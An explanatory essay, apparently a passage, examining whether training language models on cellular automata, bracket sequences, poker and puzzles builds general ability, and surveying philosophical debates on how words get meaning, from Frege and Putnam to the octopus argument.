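0 1 1 1 0 0 1 1
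1 1 0 1 0 1 1 1
```

A wider grid would show patterns that move, collide and change one another. With a suitable first row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. Under Rule 168, by contrast, the row soon becomes uniform, and under Rule 179 it settles into a pattern that repeats every two steps. Some other rules produce rows that look like random noise.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, used these automata to test whether a system can become intelligent by predicting the behavior of something unintelligent. For each rule they selected, they trained a separate network of the same type as the language model GPT-2. They then froze each network and trained only its input and output layers on new tasks, so any advantage had to come from what the network had learned from its automaton.

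The new tasks were solving an easy and a hard set of puzzles about changing shapes, predicting the next move in strong players' chess games, and finding the best move in Nim, a game in which players take objects from heaps. Networks trained on more complex automata did better on all of them. The correlation between complexity and performance was 0.73 for the easy puzzles, 0.63 for Nim, 0.44 for chess and 0.39 for the hard puzzles. Several chaotic rules led to poor results on the hard puzzles and chess. The researchers concluded that there is a "sweet spot" where data is hard to predict but not random.

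The next row depends only on the current one, so a network needs only the eight outputs to predict it. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that networks trained on complex rules also used earlier rows. They suspect that this is what helps the networks with other tasks. When they shuffled the order of the rows in a separate test, the networks learned the easy puzzles much more slowly.

The researchers conjecture that creating intelligence "may require only exposure to complexity", which goes well beyond this evidence. For the puzzles and Nim, they measured how quickly a network reached a set accuracy, and most networks eventually solved the puzzles almost perfectly. Training on a complex automaton therefore helped networks learn certain patterns faster, which is far short of intelligence. They also do not state outright whether their networks began with random settings or with GPT-2's published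 ones, which came from training on web pages.

### Automata and brackets before text

Later researchers tested the idea by briefly training language models on data from simple rules before their usual training on text, a step they call pre-pretraining. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on sequences of balanced brackets, in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one. Accuracy at finding an item in a long list rose from 10% to 98%. Data from Rule 110, a simple cellular automaton, helped with a form of addition instead, so the benefit depended on which skill the data exercised. Shuffling the sequences removed the benefit.

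Jiang and colleagues then trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). A model trained first on a small amount of rule-generated data needed only 55% as much ordinary text to predict such text as accurately as a model without that first step.

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used a more varied kind of automaton. Its grid has 12 by 12 cells, each with ten possible values, and its rule is a small neural network with random settings. Every sequence comes from a different rule, so a model has to work out each new rule from the rows it has seen instead of memorising one. An initial stage of training on 164 million tokens (words or other small units of data) from these automata lowered the model's perplexity on web text by about 6%. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about what comes next, and a value of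 10 is equivalent to choosing between ten equally likely words. The automata helped more than an initial stage with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

The effect on reasoning was less clear. When the model could make 32 attempts at each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, its success rate rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On BIG-bench Lite, a collection of reasoning tasks, it rose from 25.9% to 36.5% with four attempts but fell from 15.4% to 15.0% with one.

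Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, reproduced one of these experiments and got a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. They then started training with much smaller random numbers in the layer that represents words. This change alone improved the ordinary model by 9%, and the advantage of the automata disappeared. Much of the original gain may therefore have come from making up for a poor starting point.

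They also gave each method the same total amount of computation. In every setting they tried, models trained only on text predicted new text at least as well as models trained partly on automata or brackets, even when they had only 100 million tokens of text and had to repeat them. Rule-generated data did help when added to a fixed supply of 50 or 100 million tokens of text, which is comparable to the amount of language a person may learn from. With a billion tokens of text and good starting settings, the benefit disappeared.

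Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, are more optimistic. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters and found that training on bracket sequences still raised average scores on ten benchmarks. With a 3-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens of text, the gain was between 1 and 2 points. The model got better at retrieving information from much earlier in a passage, which matching brackets also requires, but not reliably better at grammar. When the researchers removed web text, leaving only code and mathematics, the average gain fell to 0.2 points.

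The two groups disagree partly because Stern and colleagues mainly measured how well a model predicts text, while Yamaguchi and colleagues mainly measured benchmark scores. Their comparisons with extra text also differ, because Yamaguchi and colleagues restarted the training schedule between the extra text and the main text. According to Stern and colleagues, this makes the text-only model worse than it needs to be.

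The choice of rule also matters. An exercise in removing duplicates from a list helped in Jiang and colleagues' experiments but lowered average scores by 7.2 points in Yamaguchi and colleagues'. Two of the 2024 paper's claims have held up. A simple world can teach a network a useful operation, such as looking back for the right item, and the structure of the data matters. All of these language models also trained on human text, and Lee and colleagues leave open whether automata could replace it.

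### From poker to mathematics

Researchers have reported larger gains from the opposite order, training a language model on text first and then on games or puzzles. Three projects from 2025 did this in different ways.

In *SPIRAL* (2025), a model plays simple two-player games against itself. One is Kuhn poker, which is played with only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip, receives one card and may bet one more chip. Suppose a player with the queen faces a bet. Calling costs one chip and could win the three already in the pot, so it pays off on average if more than a quarter of such bets are bluffs. *SPIRAL* found that the model learned to make calculations like this and to work through cases one by one, and that it used the same methods on mathematics problems.

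The model in *Absolute Zero* (2025) invents programming puzzles and tries to solve them. It may have to find a program's output, an input that would produce a given output, or a program that fits several examples. For instance, a program might double every number in a list and reverse the order, turning 1, 2, 3 into 6, 4, 2. Running the program shows whether an answer is right. The model also earns a reward for setting good puzzles. The reward is 0.75 for a puzzle it solves on a quarter of its attempts, and zero for one it always or never solves. This keeps the puzzles near the limit of its ability, much as self-play gave AlphaZero an opponent of equal strength.

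*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of more than 100 puzzle generators for subjects such as algebra, logic and graph theory, as well as common games. The generators can produce a practically unlimited supply of puzzles at adjustable difficulty, and each has a checker.

| | Starting model | Training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SPIRAL* | Qwen3-4B-Base | Kuhn poker against itself | 8.6 points on mathematics tests, 8.4 on general reasoning tests |
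| *Absolute Zero* | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Programming puzzles of its own | 15.2 points on mathematics tests, 5.0 on programming tests |
| Stojanovski and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Generated mathematics problems | About 10 points on MATH (competition problems), under 1 on GSM8K |

The poker result is the most surprising, since the game has only three cards and no obvious connection with competition mathematics. The Reasoning Gym model was trained and tested on mathematics, so its result is the least surprising.

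### Did the games create the ability?

All three starting models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family and had already learned from trillions of tokens of text. *Absolute Zero* is named for the absence of human-written problems in the final stage of training, but its algorithm requires a pretrained language model. Training on poker may have led the model to use methods it had already learned from textbooks, rather than teaching it new ones.

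The size of the gains fits this explanation. In *Absolute Zero*, the version of Qwen with extra training on code gained 15.2 points in mathematics, while the ordinary version gained 10.9. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of about the same size, gained only about 3 points on mathematics and programming combined, compared with about 10 for the Qwen coding model. *SPIRAL* also tested a model that had already learned to reason at length, which improved by only about 2 points. However, a model that knows more may simply learn better, so these comparisons do not rule out that the games taught something new.

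Some models need to learn very little in order to improve. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with several kinds of reward, some of which had little or nothing to do with whether the answer was right.

| What earned a reward | Gain on the MATH-500 test |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
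| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A random draw, whatever the answer | 21.4 points |
| An answer in the right format | 13.8 points |

A random draw carries no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned any from it. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly gained little from the spurious rewards or got worse. An improvement in Qwen after reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that the training taught it anything.

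Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to the training algorithm, which limits how far a word's probability can rise in one step. If the limit is 20%, a word with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4%, but a word at 90% never reaches its limit, because no probability can exceed 100%. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model is already likely to do. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math often worked through problems by writing code, even though it could not run the code, and it was right more often when it did so. Random rewards made this habit more common. Llama and OLMo models had no such helpful habit.

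*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives another explanation, that Qwen had already seen the test questions. When asked to complete MATH-500 questions from their first 60%, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly about 55% of the time, compared with about 4% for Llama 3.1 8B. On questions published after Qwen's release, its rate fell to zero. The researchers also generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised, and on these only correct rewards led to steady improvement.

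*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memory explanation by identifying layers in the network that seem to switch it from reasoning to recall. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) puts more weight on the way random rewards change how evenly a model spreads probability over possible answers. Its training problems do not appear in the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, so its authors consider them uncontaminated. Even if they are, a model may still have memorised the test.

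The gains from poker may still be real. Winning at poker depends on playing well, and a later version of *SPIRAL* reports improvements in Llama models too. But its mathematics tests include MATH-500, and researchers would need to repeat the training with random rewards to know how much of the gain came from the game.

### Experiments that could separate the two explanations

To test whether a game creates general ability or only brings out ability learned from text, researchers could train two copies of a network on the game, one starting from random weights and the other pretrained on text. They would train each copy once with real rewards and once with random ones, then test all four resulting networks on newly generated problems. Real rewards should help both copies if the game creates general ability, but only the pretrained copy if the game just brings out ability learned from text.

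A network trained without any text can't read a mathematics problem. The new problems could use the game's own symbols, for instance with different cards and bet sizes, but that would test only a narrow kind of transfer. Alternatively, researchers could train every network briefly on the same text after the game. The studies of automata and brackets did nearly this. They found mostly small benefits, which disappeared with more text in Stern and colleagues' experiments but lasted in Yamaguchi and colleagues'. Those networks only predicted sequences, though, and a network might learn more from a game with an opponent.

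A more practical version would be to pretrain several models on text with all, half or none of the worked mathematics removed, and then have each one play poker. If the model that had never seen a worked solution gained as much as the others, it must have learned something from the game. If the gain grew with the amount of mathematics in the text, that would suggest that the game mainly brings out what the model already learned from the text, although a better-prepared model might also learn more from the game.

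Giving the original model many attempts at each problem also helps show whether training added a new ability. In 2025 researchers at Tsinghua University found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but their starting models solved at least as many problems when both had hundreds of attempts. Training had apparently made the models more reliable at things they could already sometimes do. Later that year, researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer on a mixture that included puzzles from Reasoning Gym. The trained model could solve some puzzles that its starting model failed on every attempt. This is better evidence of a new ability, but the starting model could already read instructions and write long chains of reasoning, neither of which it had learned from puzzles.

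## How does meaning depend on context?

The three cards in Kuhn poker need no meaning outside the game. A player only needs to know their ranking, in which a queen beats a jack and loses to a king. Most words are less self-contained. According to the meaning claim, context fixes what words and actions mean, but "context" covers at least four different things, and a machine can have some of them without the others.

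One kind of context is the sentence a word appears in. In 1884 the German logician Gottlob Frege, who was trying to say what numbers are, laid down the rule that one should never ask what a word means in isolation, only what it means in a sentence. Someone who asks what "four" stands for on its own will probably look for an object or a mental picture, and neither is a satisfactory answer. It is easier to explain what makes "Jupiter has four moons" true. Ambiguous words are the simplest illustration of the rule, though Frege was not writing about them. Nobody can tell what "bank" means until it appears next to "river" or "money".

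Meaning also depends on what people are doing together. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a builder and an assistant whose whole language consists of "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam". When the builder calls out "slab", he is ordering the assistant to bring one. Two people checking a delivery could use the same word to report that a slab had arrived. The meaning of an action depends on context too. For example, what a language model learns from breaking a rule can depend on whether its instructions allowed it.

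The meaning of a word can also depend on the reader's knowledge of the world. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of the first researchers in machine translation, gave an example in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). A boy called John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Readers take "pen" to mean a playpen because they know that a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen, although the story doesn't mention sizes. The mathematician Warren Weaver had argued in 1949 that one can settle the meaning of any word by looking at enough words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers, who use their own knowledge, but not for a machine that has none.

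The last kind of context is the speaker's surroundings. Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, imagines Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps, which looks and tastes like water, has a different chemical formula, shortened to XYZ. In 1750, nobody on either planet knows what the liquid is made of. Oscar on Earth and his double on Twin Earth have the same thoughts and feelings when they say "water", but Oscar is talking about H₂O and his double is talking about XYZ. If so, nothing inside their heads can explain why the word refers to different liquids.

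Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, and his idea of each was the same. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because some people in his community could tell the two apart. He called this the division of linguistic labour.

### How attention moves a word

A language model uses an operation called attention to adjust how it represents each word based on the rest of the sentence. The model represents each word as a vector, or list of numbers. Real vectors have thousands of numbers with no simple labels, but suppose each has only two, the first for rivers and the second for money. "River" is (2, 0) and "money" is (0, 2). "Bank" can relate to either, so it starts at (1, 1). Small words such as "the" are (0, 0).

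In the phrase "river past the bank", the model first scores each word's relevance to "bank" by multiplying the matching numbers in the two words' vectors and adding the products. For "river", the score is 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2. The model then raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results to get weights that add up to 1.

| Word | Vector | Score | e to the power of the score | Weight |
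|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (2, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.44 |
| past | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.06 |
| the | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.06 |
| bank | (1, 1) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.44 |

The new vector for "bank" is the weighted average of all four: 0.44 × (2, 0) + 0.44 × (1, 1) = (1.32, 0.44). Its river number is now three times its money number. In "money in the bank", the same steps give (0.44, 1.32).

A real model uses three learned versions of each vector, two for the scores and one for the average. It adds the average to the old vector instead of replacing it, and repeats the operation in dozens of layers. The principle is the same, and it fits Frege's rule quite well, because the vector the model ends up with for "bank" depends on the words around it.

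This calculation fails on an example from Bar-Hillel. In "The pen was in the inkstand", the pen is for writing. In "The inkstand was in the pen", it is an enclosure. The two sentences contain the same words, so the simple calculation gives "pen" the same vector in both. Real models also receive information about word order, so they can tell the sentences apart. But word order helps only if the model has already learned that inkstands do not fit inside writing pens. Attention applies such knowledge, but the model has to acquire it from training.

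Attention does not resolve the other two kinds of dependence either. A transcript may contain clues that "slab" is an order, but a model cannot attend to a routine between the builder and the assistant that nobody wrote down. Copies of a model on Earth and Twin Earth would do the same calculations with the word "water". If Putnam is right, those calculations cannot determine which liquid the word refers to.

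### SHRDLU and the microworld objection

SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd wrote at MIT in about 1970, had something of all four kinds of context, but in a tiny simulated world. A person typed instructions in English, and the program used an arm to move coloured blocks and pyramids around a table. In one demonstration, Winograd told it to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it into the box. SHRDLU replied that it took "it" to mean the taller block, and then carried out the instruction. It could also explain why it had moved something, and it could learn new words. Once told that a "steeple" was a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, it could build one.

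SHRDLU closely resembled Wittgenstein's assistant. The program and its user shared an activity, because every sentence was about the blocks. Winograd had written in all the knowledge that its world required. Its words also referred to something definite, since "the red block" meant a particular entry in the computer's memory.

Researchers at MIT called such settings microworlds and hoped to reach general intelligence by extending and combining them. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, argued in the 1979 edition of *What Computers Can't Do* that this would fail because everyday life is not a collection of separate worlds. What people call the world of business or the world of the theatre is a specialised part of everyday life, and it makes sense only to someone who already understands much of the rest. A microworld works because it leaves out those connections, so combining several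 microworlds does not restore them.

Suppose someone asks SHRDLU to sell the red block. A programmer could define selling as moving the block to the buyer's side of the table and moving some money the other way. But then the program could not distinguish a sale from a loan, a bribe or a children's game of shops. Those distinctions depend on what people own, want and promise each other, and SHRDLU's world includes none of these things.

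Bar-Hillel had described a similar trap in translation, where a program can seem nearly finished when most of the effort remains. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings. If a program cuts these to about eighty, that can still leave four words with three possible translations each (3⁴ = 81), and he expected those four to take many times as much effort as all the others. Winograd came to accept much of the criticism, and in 1986 he and Fernando Flores published a book in which they doubted whether programs like SHRDLU could ever understand language as people do.

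### Did training on text escape the objection?

The obvious reply to Dreyfus is that language models are not confined to a microworld. Nobody had to define "sell" for them. They learn about sales together with loans, bribes and children's games, because the same text describes them all.

This reply is compatible with much of Dreyfus's argument. Developers started with writing that came from all of everyday life, rather than building everyday life out of separate pieces. If Dreyfus was right about how the pieces depend on each other, that may be why text succeeded where microworlds had failed.

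The reply is harder to evaluate. "The box was in the pen" is now a poor test, because the example is famous and a model may have read the answer. Winograd had thought of a better kind of example. In "The city councillors refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councillors, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. In 2012 Hector Levesque and two colleagues proposed a set of such sentence pairs as a test of machine intelligence, and by 2019 the best language models were getting about 90% right.

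Many of these sentences were already on the internet, and some could be solved by simple associations between words. So in 2019 researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 new problems, after filtering out many that a program could solve by association. The best model at the time scored 79%, compared with 94% for people. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 87.5%. This is good evidence that models learn from text much of the background knowledge Bar-Hillel had in mind.

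Bar-Hillel dismissed the idea of giving a machine an encyclopedia as "utterly chimerical". He argued that people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that there are exactly eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them all. He accepted that a machine might make the same inferences, but he knew of no serious proposal for getting it to make them when a person would. Training on text has turned out to be a fairly good way to do this, without anyone having to list the facts or specify when to infer them.

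Text still leaves out a lot of context. It does not record what a family means by "the usual place", or what the last shift in a warehouse agreed to do with the red boxes. A newcomer would not know these things either and would have to ask. A model can often ask too, so this looks like a lack of information rather than a barrier in principle.

Developers now follow pretraining with practice in replicas of shops and offices. These are microworlds again, which is more awkward for the reply. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, training a small model in one such domain made it worse in the others, as Dreyfus might have expected. However, the experiments measured success at tasks, not understanding of words.

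Dreyfus also thought that human understanding depends on having a body and on caring how things turn out. A model can work out who feared violence with nothing at stake in the demonstration. Higher scores will not settle whether that counts as understanding, because people disagree about what understanding is.

### What "tree" means in a simulated forest

Winograd could look up which entry in SHRDLU's memory "the red block" stood for. It is harder to tell what a word stands for when an agent learns it inside a simulation. An agent might, for example, spend its whole life in a simulated forest. The other agents there use "tree" for the tall things that block the way and drop fruit, and it learns to do the same. It has never seen a real tree or read a human sentence. The symbol grounding problem is the general question of how symbols get connected to things. This agent has things to connect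 its word to, but it is not obvious what they are.

Putnam's best-known example of such a case, from *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), is a brain that has always lived in a vat, with a computer supplying its experiences. When it thinks "there is a tree in front of me", its experience is just like that of a person looking at a tree. But it has never had any contact with trees, even indirectly, so its word "tree" cannot refer to them. The word may instead refer to trees in the computer's images, or to whatever in the program causes the experiences. Putnam concluded that if such a brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", the thought is false, because its word "vat" does not refer to the real vat that holds it. The thought is also false for anyone who is not in a vat, so nobody can ever think it truly.

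By the same argument, the agent's "tree" refers to something in the simulator. But Putnam supposed that his vat came about by chance, whereas a simulated forest has designers who modelled its trees on real ones. If the agent had learned English from people, it might even be able to refer to real trees because other speakers can recognise them, as Putnam could with elms. An agent that learned the word only from other agents has a much weaker link to real trees, through the designers' work rather than anyone's use of the word.

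Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. Suppose physicists discovered that all particles consist of bits processed by a deeper computation. People would conclude that trees ultimately consist of bits, but they would still believe in trees. Chalmers argues that someone who has always lived in a simulation is in the same position. Her word "tree" refers to a digital object, and most of her everyday beliefs about trees are true. He does not rely on Putnam's idea that words refer to what causes people to use them, because a cause is sometimes not enough to give a word a referent. Chemists once used the word "phlogiston" to explain real fires, but it referred to nothing.

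In *The Virtual and the Real*, Chalmers (2018) argues that virtual objects are real digital objects and not fictions. A simulated tree is a pattern of data that exists whether or not anyone is looking at it, and it can block an agent's path. In *Virtual Realism*, Beisbart (2019) objects that the galaxies in astronomers' simulations would then be real objects too. One difference is that nobody lives in those galaxies, and Chalmers's 2003 paper requires a simulation to be the source of its inhabitant's experiences. Whether an artificial agent has experiences is unknown, but the simulated forest supplies everything the agent senses and responds to everything it does.

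*Chalmers on virtual reality*, by Koch, sets out five tests of reality from Chalmers's book *Reality+*: whether a thing exists, can affect other things, is independent of anyone's mind, is roughly as people believe it to be, and is a genuine example of its kind. For an experienced headset user, a virtual tree passes the first four. Chalmers accepts that it fails the fifth, since the user has real trees to compare it with.

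Koch argues that passing four of the five tests shows very little. A man dressed as Gandalf exists, affects other people, does not depend on anyone's mind and fools no adult, yet when he "saves Frodo's life" the rescue is fiction. The objection seems right about virtual reality headsets, but the agent's case is closer to a permanent simulation, and Koch grants, for the sake of argument, that objects in a permanent simulation pass all five tests. The agent can correctly call the objects around it trees even though its designers can correctly call them imitations, because the agent and its designers use the word "tree" for different things.

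Chalmers's main example is a simulation that tracks every particle, and training environments are far cruder. The agent's trees may have no cells, and there may be nothing beyond the edge of the map. Chalmers thinks that such gaps make some beliefs false without affecting the others. The agent would be wrong to think that its trees contain sap, but would still be right that a tree is on its left. Chalmers (2024) similarly accepts in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* that many distant people and places would not exist in a small simulation.

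### A structure common to both

Another possible answer is that "tree" refers to a structure that simulated and real trees share, whatever they are made of. Putnam rejected a similar theory about "water", on which the word means the same on both planets but applies to whichever liquid plays the role of water locally. He thought that a person who points at a glass and says "this is water" means the particular liquid in the glass, so XYZ would not be water even on a planet where it filled the oceans.

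The meaning of "water" seems to depend on context, but Chalmers holds that "friend" and "action" keep their meaning inside a simulation. Hanley (2016), in *Skepticism revisited*, suggests that words like these classify things by what they do, whereas "water" classifies them by what they are made of. He adds that many words are hard to place in either group. It is unclear, for example, whether a river has to contain H₂O or could contain any liquid.

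"Tree" is also hard to place, but it is probably less like "water" than it first appears. The tall, woody form of trees evolved many times in different groups of plants, and an oak is more closely related to a strawberry than to a pine. Trees mostly have that form in common, and a simulation could reproduce much of it. This argument is less convincing for "oak", since something could have the shape of an oak without being one.

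The simulated tree also has to share enough of a real tree's structure. Juul (2019) points out in *Virtual Reality* that virtual worlds always copy their originals selectively. In a simple training environment, a tree may be a brown cylinder that blocks the way, which resembles a lamp post as much as a tree. If it also grows, gives shade, loses its leaves and burns, the case for a common meaning is much stronger. On this answer, what an agent's words mean depends partly on how rich its environment is.

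Playing the right role may not be enough. In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, Chalmers discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Christopher Peacocke in which sounds move around a flat world and affect only sounds of similar pitch. Pitch then plays part of the role of a third dimension, but Peacocke denies that it is a dimension of space. Chalmers replies that if differences in pitch had always caused people's experiences of depth, they would say they had discovered what depth really was. He is less sure about a world in which pitch played no part in perception.

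Chalmers's own view differs slightly from the common-structure answer. He thinks a role picks out whatever fills it, as "the captain" picks out a different person on each ship. In the simulation, the role of space therefore picks out something digital.

### Moving the agent to a real forest

Now suppose engineers put the agent in a robot and take it to a real forest without telling it. It stops in front of an oak and says, "That's a tree."

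On Putnam's view, the sentence is false. Hanley likewise says that a person who is suddenly on Twin Earth, points at a lake and thinks "that's water" is mistaken. People may not notice the error at first. In Putnam's story, visitors from Earth assume that "water" means the same on both planets until they find out what the liquid is.

Chalmers discusses the opposite case, in which someone who has lived in the ordinary world enters a simulation without knowing it. She seems to be in Las Vegas and believes she is, but she is wrong, because her idea of Las Vegas still refers to the city in the world where she has spent most of her life. By the same reasoning, the agent's "tree" still refers to digital trees, so the agent is wrong about the oak. The word's reference could presumably shift after enough years among real trees, though it is hard to see how anyone could tell exactly when.

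If the word refers to a common structure, the agent is right about the oak from the start, but some of its older beliefs are less accurate. Suppose no tree in the simulation ever fell over, and the agent believes that trees never fall. That belief is false if the word also covers real trees, because real trees do fall.

| View | What "tree" referred to in the simulation | "That's a tree", said of the oak | "Trees never fall" |
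|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam | Something in the images or the program | False | True of what the word refers to |
| Chalmers | Real digital objects | False at first | True of the digital trees |
| Common structure | Anything with the shared structure | True | False, because real trees fall |

If the oak then falls on the robot, the views differ on what mistake the agent made. On Putnam's and Chalmers's views, the agent had a true belief about its old trees but mistook the oak for one of them. On the common-structure view, it correctly recognised the oak as a tree but had a false belief about trees.

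In *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*, Putnam (1982) says that he would translate a Twin Earth speaker's "water" simply as "water", despite what his theory might suggest, and would add a footnote about XYZ only for some purposes. Similarly, someone who wants the robot to lead them to the nearest tree can do without a footnote, but someone who wants to know whether its beliefs were ever about real forests needs one.

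None of the three views predicts how the robot will behave. Oscar and his double act alike although they are talking about different liquids, and the robot's success depends on whether oaks respond to it as its old trees did. What "tree" refers to could affect the robot's behaviour only once it can tell the two kinds of tree apart. Suppose it learned in the simulation never to cut down a tree, and then finds out that all its old trees were data. If "tree" refers to the common structure, the rule already covers oaks. If it refers only to the digital trees, the robot could correctly conclude that the rule does not cover oaks, and the engineers would have to give it another rule that does.

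## Can text stand in for the world?

The agent in the simulated forest could bump into simulated trees, but a language model in pretraining has only what people have written about trees. Two well-known arguments conclude that text alone is not enough for a machine to learn what its words mean.

The older one is about the computer programs of its time, which stored knowledge as symbols and rules. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Someone who already speaks another language might just manage it, as code-breakers have managed similar things. Harnad thought it would be impossible for someone with no first language, because each definition leads only to more symbols that need defining. His argument runs as follows:

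- A symbol system handles symbols purely by their shape, according to rules.
- Defining a symbol by means of other symbols gives it a meaning only if those others already have one.
- So unless something other than more symbols connects some of them to the world, any meaning they seem to have comes from the people who read them.

Harnad's solution was to connect a few basic words to the world through the senses. A person who can recognise horses and stripes can then recognise their first zebra from the description "a horse with stripes" alone. In 2016 he and several colleagues analysed dictionaries as networks of definitions and found that about 1% of the words could define all the rest. On this view, a learner can get the meanings of nearly all words from text, provided it learns that 1% some other way.

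### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) make a similar case against language models. They imagine two English speakers who live alone on separate islands and message each other through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at spotting patterns. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders.

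Small talk goes well. When the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can only reply with something like "Cool idea, great job!", because it doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it has nothing useful to offer. Bender and Koller's reasoning has three premises:

- Meaning is a relation between words and something outside language, namely what a speaker intends to communicate.
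- Text by itself is only form, the marks on the page.
- Form does not contain enough information for a learner to work out that relation.

"Climbing towards NLU: On Meaning, Form, and Understanding in the Age of Data" concludes that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets. The paper compares such a system to a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub but never shown what any of them does when it runs.

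Bender and Koller acknowledge that their argument has a limited scope. Some programs come with tests that list inputs and correct outputs, and a learner able to interpret them could learn part of what the code means. Photographs paired with text could help in the same way. Developers now give most leading models images, feedback or practice in running code, so the argument strictly applies only to pretraining on text.

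The octopus argument's prediction about behaviour has not held up well. When Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" But Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) pointed out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that later models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. These models have an advantage over the octopus because they were trained on physics textbooks and survival guides, while the octopus overheard only two people's messages.

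One could reply that good advice doesn't require meaning. Bender and Koller reasoned this way about translation. They wrote that if a program trained on separate texts in two languages learned to translate accurately, it would follow that accurate translation does not require understanding. With this defense, no test of what a model can do could refute the argument, but the argument is also less useful for predicting what text-trained models will fail at.

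### Three replies

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the premise that meaning is a link to something outside language. There is no object that "justice" stands for, and people understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such thing exists. Even "postage stamp" does not depend on a particular kind of object, since a stamp could be a barcode or, for intelligent ants, a smell. Something counts as a stamp because people pay for it and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered.

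They think a word's meaning comes mostly from its conceptual role, or how it relates to other concepts, and that reference is an optional part of that role. They also think a model can recover many of these relations from text because human concepts produced the text. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements, which is possible because gravity causes those movements.

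These examples show that a word can have meaning without a referent, but they are less persuasive about "coconut". Oscar and his double on Twin Earth relate "water" to all the same concepts but talk about different liquids. Piantadosi and Hill also accept that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like, and an islander searching for a coconut would need that part.

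In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) reject the premise that text is only form. Suppose ants crawling over sand happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The pattern doesn't refer to anyone. But suppose Luke, a student, reads that sentence in an article and texts it to a friend. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since the proof was Kurt Gödel's. Luke knows nothing else about Peano and could not tell him from Gödel, but the name he used still refers to Peano because it reached Luke through a chain of speakers that goes back to Peano himself.

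The text used to train a language model has the same kind of history. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's lack of experience does not prevent its words from referring to things. They argue that reference depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers, which they leave open. But they imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns English entirely through a text screen. They suspect most people would accept Izzy as a speaker.

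Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that a word's history alone cannot settle what it refers to. Whenever people have used "water" near H₂O, they have also been near oxygen, which water contains, so the history doesn't explain why the word refers to water and not to oxygen. Ostertag adds that Saul Kripke, the philosopher who proposed the chain of speakers, thought each new speaker must intend to use a name for the same person as the speaker they got it from. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) makes the same point about Putnam. It is an open question whether a language model can intend this, so the appeal to history has not yet shown that a model's words refer.

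Even if this argument succeeds, it may not matter much to the islanders. Luke can refer to Peano but could not pick him out in a photograph. The octopus's word "coconut" might likewise refer to coconuts without the octopus being any better at finding one. Mandelkern and Linzen recognise that their question differs from Bender and Koller's, which is about what a system can learn.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that meaning needs a connection to the world, but reject Harnad's idea that the senses have to provide it. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding: linking a word to a thing in the world, to sensory and motor representations, to other words, to an understanding shared with another speaker, or to a store of facts. Only the first solves Harnad's problem. A camera does not automatically supply that link, because a picture of a dog inside a computer is another representation,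 and someone still has to explain what makes it about a dog.

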